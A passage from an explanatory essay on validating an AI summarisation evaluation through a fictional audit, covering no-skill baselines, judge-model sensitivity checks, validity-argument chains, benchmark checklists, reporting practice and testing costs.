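- **Required points.** Three professionals read each document and agree on four to six points that a summary must include, before they see any summaries.
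- **Separate scores.** Faithfulness is 1 + 9 × the share of claims that the source supports. Coverage is 1 + 9 × the share of required points included. Readability gets its own mark. A summary's main score is the lower of faithfulness and coverage, so good prose can't make up for a failure in either.
- **More varied documents.** The new set has 50 news reports, 50 long features, 50 company reports and 50 sets of meeting minutes.

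All 200 documents are new because the auditor designed the repairs after seeing the first results, and could have kept adjusting the rules until the baselines did badly on the old articles.

Before the new run, the auditor also writes down the pass conditions. For each kind of document, the system must get a main score of at least 7.5 and beat the best no-skill baseline by at least 1.5 points. The judge must have an invariance of at least 0.90, and a sensitivity of at least 0.75 for each kind of content edit.

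| System | Faithfulness | Coverage | Readability | Main score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The developer's system | 9.8 | 8.0 | 9.3 | 7.9 |
| Opening sentences, up to the limit | 10.0 | 5.1 | 8.7 | 5.1 |
| Whole document | 10.0 | 10.0 | 8.5 | 3.0 |
| Fabricated facts | 2.7 | 2.6 | 9.4 | 2.2 |

The two scores come from different rules and different documents, so the drop from 9.1 to 7.9 doesn't mean that the system got worse. Its lead over the best no-skill baseline grew from 0.5 points to 2.8, and its score is now 57% of the way from that baseline to the maximum, up from 36%. The 3.0 for the whole document follows from the length penalty, so it confirms only that the rule works. The fabricated summaries still have the highest mark for readability, but that mark no longer raises their score.

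The results for each kind of document are more informative than the average:

| Main score | News reports | Features | Company reports | Minutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The developer's system | 8.6 | 8.0 | 8.1 | 6.9 |
| Opening sentences | 7.0 | 3.9 | 5.4 | 4.1 |

The system scores 4.1 points higher than the opening sentences on feature articles, which often reach their main point late. It could not have gained those points by just rewriting the opening. The system falls short of the 7.5 points it needed on meeting minutes.

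### Checking the new judge

With the new scoring, invariance is 0.94 and sensitivity, averaged over four kinds of edit, is 0.78. The judge caught 47 of 50 swapped names, 46 of 50 invented figures and 45 of 50 missing main points, but only 18 of 50 dropped qualifications, such as "may close" becoming "will close". The judge therefore fails the pass condition for dropped qualifications.

People still have to check some of the judge's decisions. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), a guide by the government evaluators in the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, recommends comparing automated scores with human judgements on a representative sample. That is sensible, but the auditor would learn little here from a representative sample alone, because the judge approved about 98% of the system's claims. If nearly all of those claims are true,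 even a judge that approved everything would agree with people nearly all the time.

The auditor therefore has people review all 27 claims that the judge flagged, out of 1,200, and a random 300 of those it approved. The reviewers confirm the 27 errors and find six more among the 300, each a dropped qualification. If the other approved claims contain errors at the same rate, the judge missed about 23, and about 50 of the 1,200 claims, or 4%, are wrong. Each summary contains about six claims, so if the errors are spread at random, more than a fifth of the summaries contain at least one.

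This estimate is rough because it is based on only six errors. Adjusting for it would hardly change the 7.9, since the main score is usually the coverage mark. For a reader who cares mostly about accuracy, the share of summaries with an error is therefore a better measure than the main score.

### The claim that survives

The results do not support the original claim, but they support something closer to this: "In English summaries of up to 100 words, the system includes about four-fifths of the points that three professionals considered essential. About one statement in 25 goes beyond the source, often by sounding too certain. These findings apply to news reports, features and company reports, but not to minutes."

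The revised claim omits the word "reliable" and mentions busy professionals only as the people who chose the points. The exclusion of minutes has to stay in the claim, because otherwise a developer could make almost any system look good by testing it on many kinds of document and leaving out those it summarised badly.

Narrowing a claim like this is a normal part of validation. Freiesleben and Zezulka do it for ImageNet, a set of labelled photographs long used to measure progress in image recognition. When other researchers rebuilt the set by the original method, models did about 11% to 14% worse, but their ranking stayed the same. Freiesleben and Zezulka conclude that ImageNet supports claims about how models rank much more securely than claims about their error rates. The 7.9 may depend just as much on the choice of documents. A ranking might be more stable, but the audit tested only one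 real system, so it can't show that this system is better than its competitors.

*Preliminary validity evidence for a platform-specific assessment tool for robotic setup* similarly concludes that the evidence justifies using a checklist for setting up surgical robots to give trainees feedback, but not yet to accredit them.

### From the score to a decision

Kane's *Validating the Interpretations and Uses of Test Scores* recommends writing out every inference between a test response and the final claim. Cook and Hatala's *Validation of educational assessments* (2016), a guide for people who test doctors, describes Kane's four inferences. Scoring turns a performance into a mark. Generalisation goes from that mark to how someone would do across the whole range of the test. Extrapolation goes from the test to real life, and the last inference goes from there to a decision.

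The table matches each test to the link it supports. It marks each link as supported, defeated or unresolved, following *When Benchmark Inferences Do Not Compose* (Reynolds, 2026).

| Link | What has to be true | Tests | Status after the repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scoring | The marks reflect faithfulness and coverage | Fabricated and copied baselines, edits, length budget, human checks | Supported, but defeated for dropped qualifications |
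| Generalisation | The system would do about as well on more documents of these kinds | Opening-sentence baseline, varied documents, margins of error, repeated runs | Supported for one run on each of three kinds; repeated runs unresolved |
| Extrapolation | Better marks mean more useful summaries at work | Comparison with other measures, corrections by real users | Unresolved |
| Decision | Relying on the summaries does more good than harm | A trial, and an estimate of what mistakes cost | Unresolved |

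The original evaluation failed at the first link, so a larger sample of news articles would not have helped. After the revision, the first two links are reasonably well supported, but nobody has shown that the summaries help anyone at work. The professionals chose the required points in a test, which is some reason to expect that summaries with those points will be useful, but it isn't evidence that people who read them make good decisions.

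Suppose the developer now finds that 40 lawyers who used the company's app made as few mistakes as lawyers who read the documents in full. Adding this result to the audit may not complete the chain. Reynolds explains that two well-supported results form a chain only if the second starts where the first ends, with the same system, population, conditions, outcome and period. If the app uses a newer model and an editor checks its summaries, the lawyers' results are good evidence about the app with an editor, but they don't show that a system with a score of 7.9 is safe without one. The developer could instead rely on the trial and drop the benchmark from the argument.

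Companies have skipped steps in this chain when making claims about their products. Reynolds describes sellers of legal research tools who advertised the tools as free of hallucinations, citing how they had built them. An independent evaluation later found hallucinations in the answers to more than 17% of queries.

How strong the chain has to be depends on the decision. In Cook and Hatala's example, the evidence for a checklist is enough to decide whether new doctors may attempt a lumbar puncture (drawing fluid from the spine) under supervision, but not to certify neurologists who will work alone. Similarly, the audited system may already be good enough for people choosing which reports to read, but someone who acts on a summary without opening the report needs evidence for the last two links.

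### The eight recommendations

The eight recommendations from Bean and colleagues each come with a short checklist. The repaired evaluation fully meets two of them.

| Recommendation | Met? | In the audit |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Define the phenomenon | Yes | The auditor defined faithfulness and coverage and scored them separately |
| 2. Measure the phenomenon and only the phenomenon | Partly | Length and polish no longer raise the main score, but the judge misses dropped qualifications |
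| 3. Construct a representative dataset for the task | Partly | There are four kinds of document, but the auditor chose them without checking what professionals read |
| 4. Acknowledge the limitations of reusing datasets | Not applicable | Every document is new |
| 5. Prepare for contamination | Partly | The documents are newer than the system, but the auditor kept none back for testing later versions |
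| 6. Use statistical methods to compare models | Yes | Scores have margins of error, and the sample was large enough to detect the 1.5-point lead |
| 7. Conduct an error analysis | Partly | People examined the false claims but not the missing points |
| 8. Justify construct validity | Partly | The auditor explained the choice of tasks and scores, but made no comparison with other summarisation tests |

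Bean and colleagues don't expect every benchmark to meet every item. They suggest publishing the checklist as an appendix, with an explanation for anything skipped.

The eight recommendations and the audit procedure overlap only partly. No checklist item explicitly calls for testing a system that lacks the skill, or for making edits that should lower the score. The second recommendation comes closest, because it advises controlling for unrelated tasks that may affect the results. A developer could make a good attempt at all eight and still not discover that fabricated summaries score 8.6. But an auditor who ran only baselines and edits could easily overlook contamination or where the documents came from. It makes sense to use the recommendations to design an evaluation, and the baselines and edits to check whether the design worked.

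### What to report

The auditor should write down the pass conditions before anyone sees a score. If the auditor had chosen them afterwards, a minimum of 6.5 would have seemed as reasonable as 7.5, and meeting minutes would have passed.

The best no-skill score should appear next to the result everywhere, including in the advertising. "7.9 out of 10, where copying the opening scores 5.1" is only a few words longer than "7.9 out of 10". In the first evaluation, "9.1, where made-up summaries score 8.6" would have shown readers that the high score was little evidence of summarising skill.

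A judge's sensitivity should be interpreted alongside its invariance. Chen and colleagues never report sensitivity without invariance, and they call a judge's sensitivity uninterpretable if its invariance falls below a minimum set in advance.

An average score should be reported with a breakdown, because very different results can produce the same mean. A system that scores 7.9 on every document has the same mean as one that scores 10 on 70% of them and 3 on the rest, but most people would much rather rely on the first. *LLJ Cards* (2026), a set of reporting guidelines for judge models, recommends separate results for this reason, along with a record of any validity tests. Publishing the marks for individual summaries lets readers check how the scores are distributed.

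Evaluators should state what a margin of error covers. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, from the American standards agency NIST, warns that common ways of reporting benchmarks can mix up different notions of performance. For example, the system's mean on these 200 documents is exactly 7.9, but its expected mean on similar documents is uncertain. If individual scores have a standard deviation of 1.5, the 95% interval for that expected mean is about 7.7 to 8.1. The interval doesn't cover how the mean might change with other kinds of document or if different professionals chose the points.

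### Is full validation too expensive?

The tests differ enormously in cost. Some of the cheapest can refute a claim on their own, so they are useful to a small company that can't afford every test for every release. The table lists the tests from cheapest to most expensive, with rough costs for the fictional audit.

| Test | Cost | What it can reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Break down existing scores by length and kind of document | Under an hour | An average that hides a weakness |
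| Write down the claim and pass conditions | Two hours | A claim that no result could contradict |
| Run three no-skill baselines | An afternoon and 600 judgements | A score that a system can earn without the skill |
| Edit summaries, with three people checking 400 pairs | 20 hours of people's time | Errors that the judge misses |
| Have two people check 327 claims | 22 hours | Errors in the system's real summaries |
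| Have three people list required points for 200 documents | 100 hours | Missing content |
| Run a trial with professionals | Months | Whether the summaries help |

The baselines are the most useful check for the effort they take. Running them would have refuted the developer's original claim in an afternoon, before anyone spent 100 hours on lists of points. Writing down the claim first still helps, because the claim specifies the skill that the baselines must lack.

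People who start with cheap tests may stop there. Cook and Hatala reviewed 417 studies of simulation-based tests for health workers and found that 306 had compared the scores of experienced and inexperienced people. This comparison is easy to make but shows little, since experienced people are better at many things. Of the 306 studies, 138 offered no evidence of how scores related to anything besides experience, what the tests covered or how reliable they were. The AI equivalent is to show that a newer model scores higher than an older one. *A contemporary approach to validity arguments*, another guide to Kane's method, advises testing the most questionable assumptions first. For the repaired evaluation, that means testing whether the summaries help people at work, which is also the most expensive assumption to test.

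Cook and Hatala repeat a rule that doctors learn, which is not to order a test if the result won't change how they treat the patient. The same rule helps decide when to stop gathering evidence about an evaluation. If the developer only wants to choose between two versions of a prompt, no plausible result from a six-month trial would be worth the wait, and the baselines and a few dozen human checks are probably enough.

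For costlier decisions, a rough calculation helps. Suppose a trial costs £30,000 and has a 20% chance of preventing a launch that would lose £500,000. It would save £100,000 on average, so it is worth running. If the launch would lose only £50,000, the average saving would be £10,000, which is less than the trial costs. These probabilities are guesses, and the calculation leaves out harm to people other than the developer, which should raise the amount spent on checking.

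A developer who can't afford a test can still publish the results, but has to leave out the part of the claim that depended on that test. Without a trial, the developer can report how many required points the summaries include, but can't claim that busy professionals can rely on them.

Exam boards have faced the same objection about cost for longer. Shaw and Crisp (2015) describe in *Reflections on a framework for validation* how Cambridge International Examinations handles it. Researchers carry out a full validation study of one or more syllabuses each year. For the others, the board plans to collect evidence that its routine work already produces. An AI company could similarly run the baselines on every release and save the full audit for its most important product or a change of judge model.
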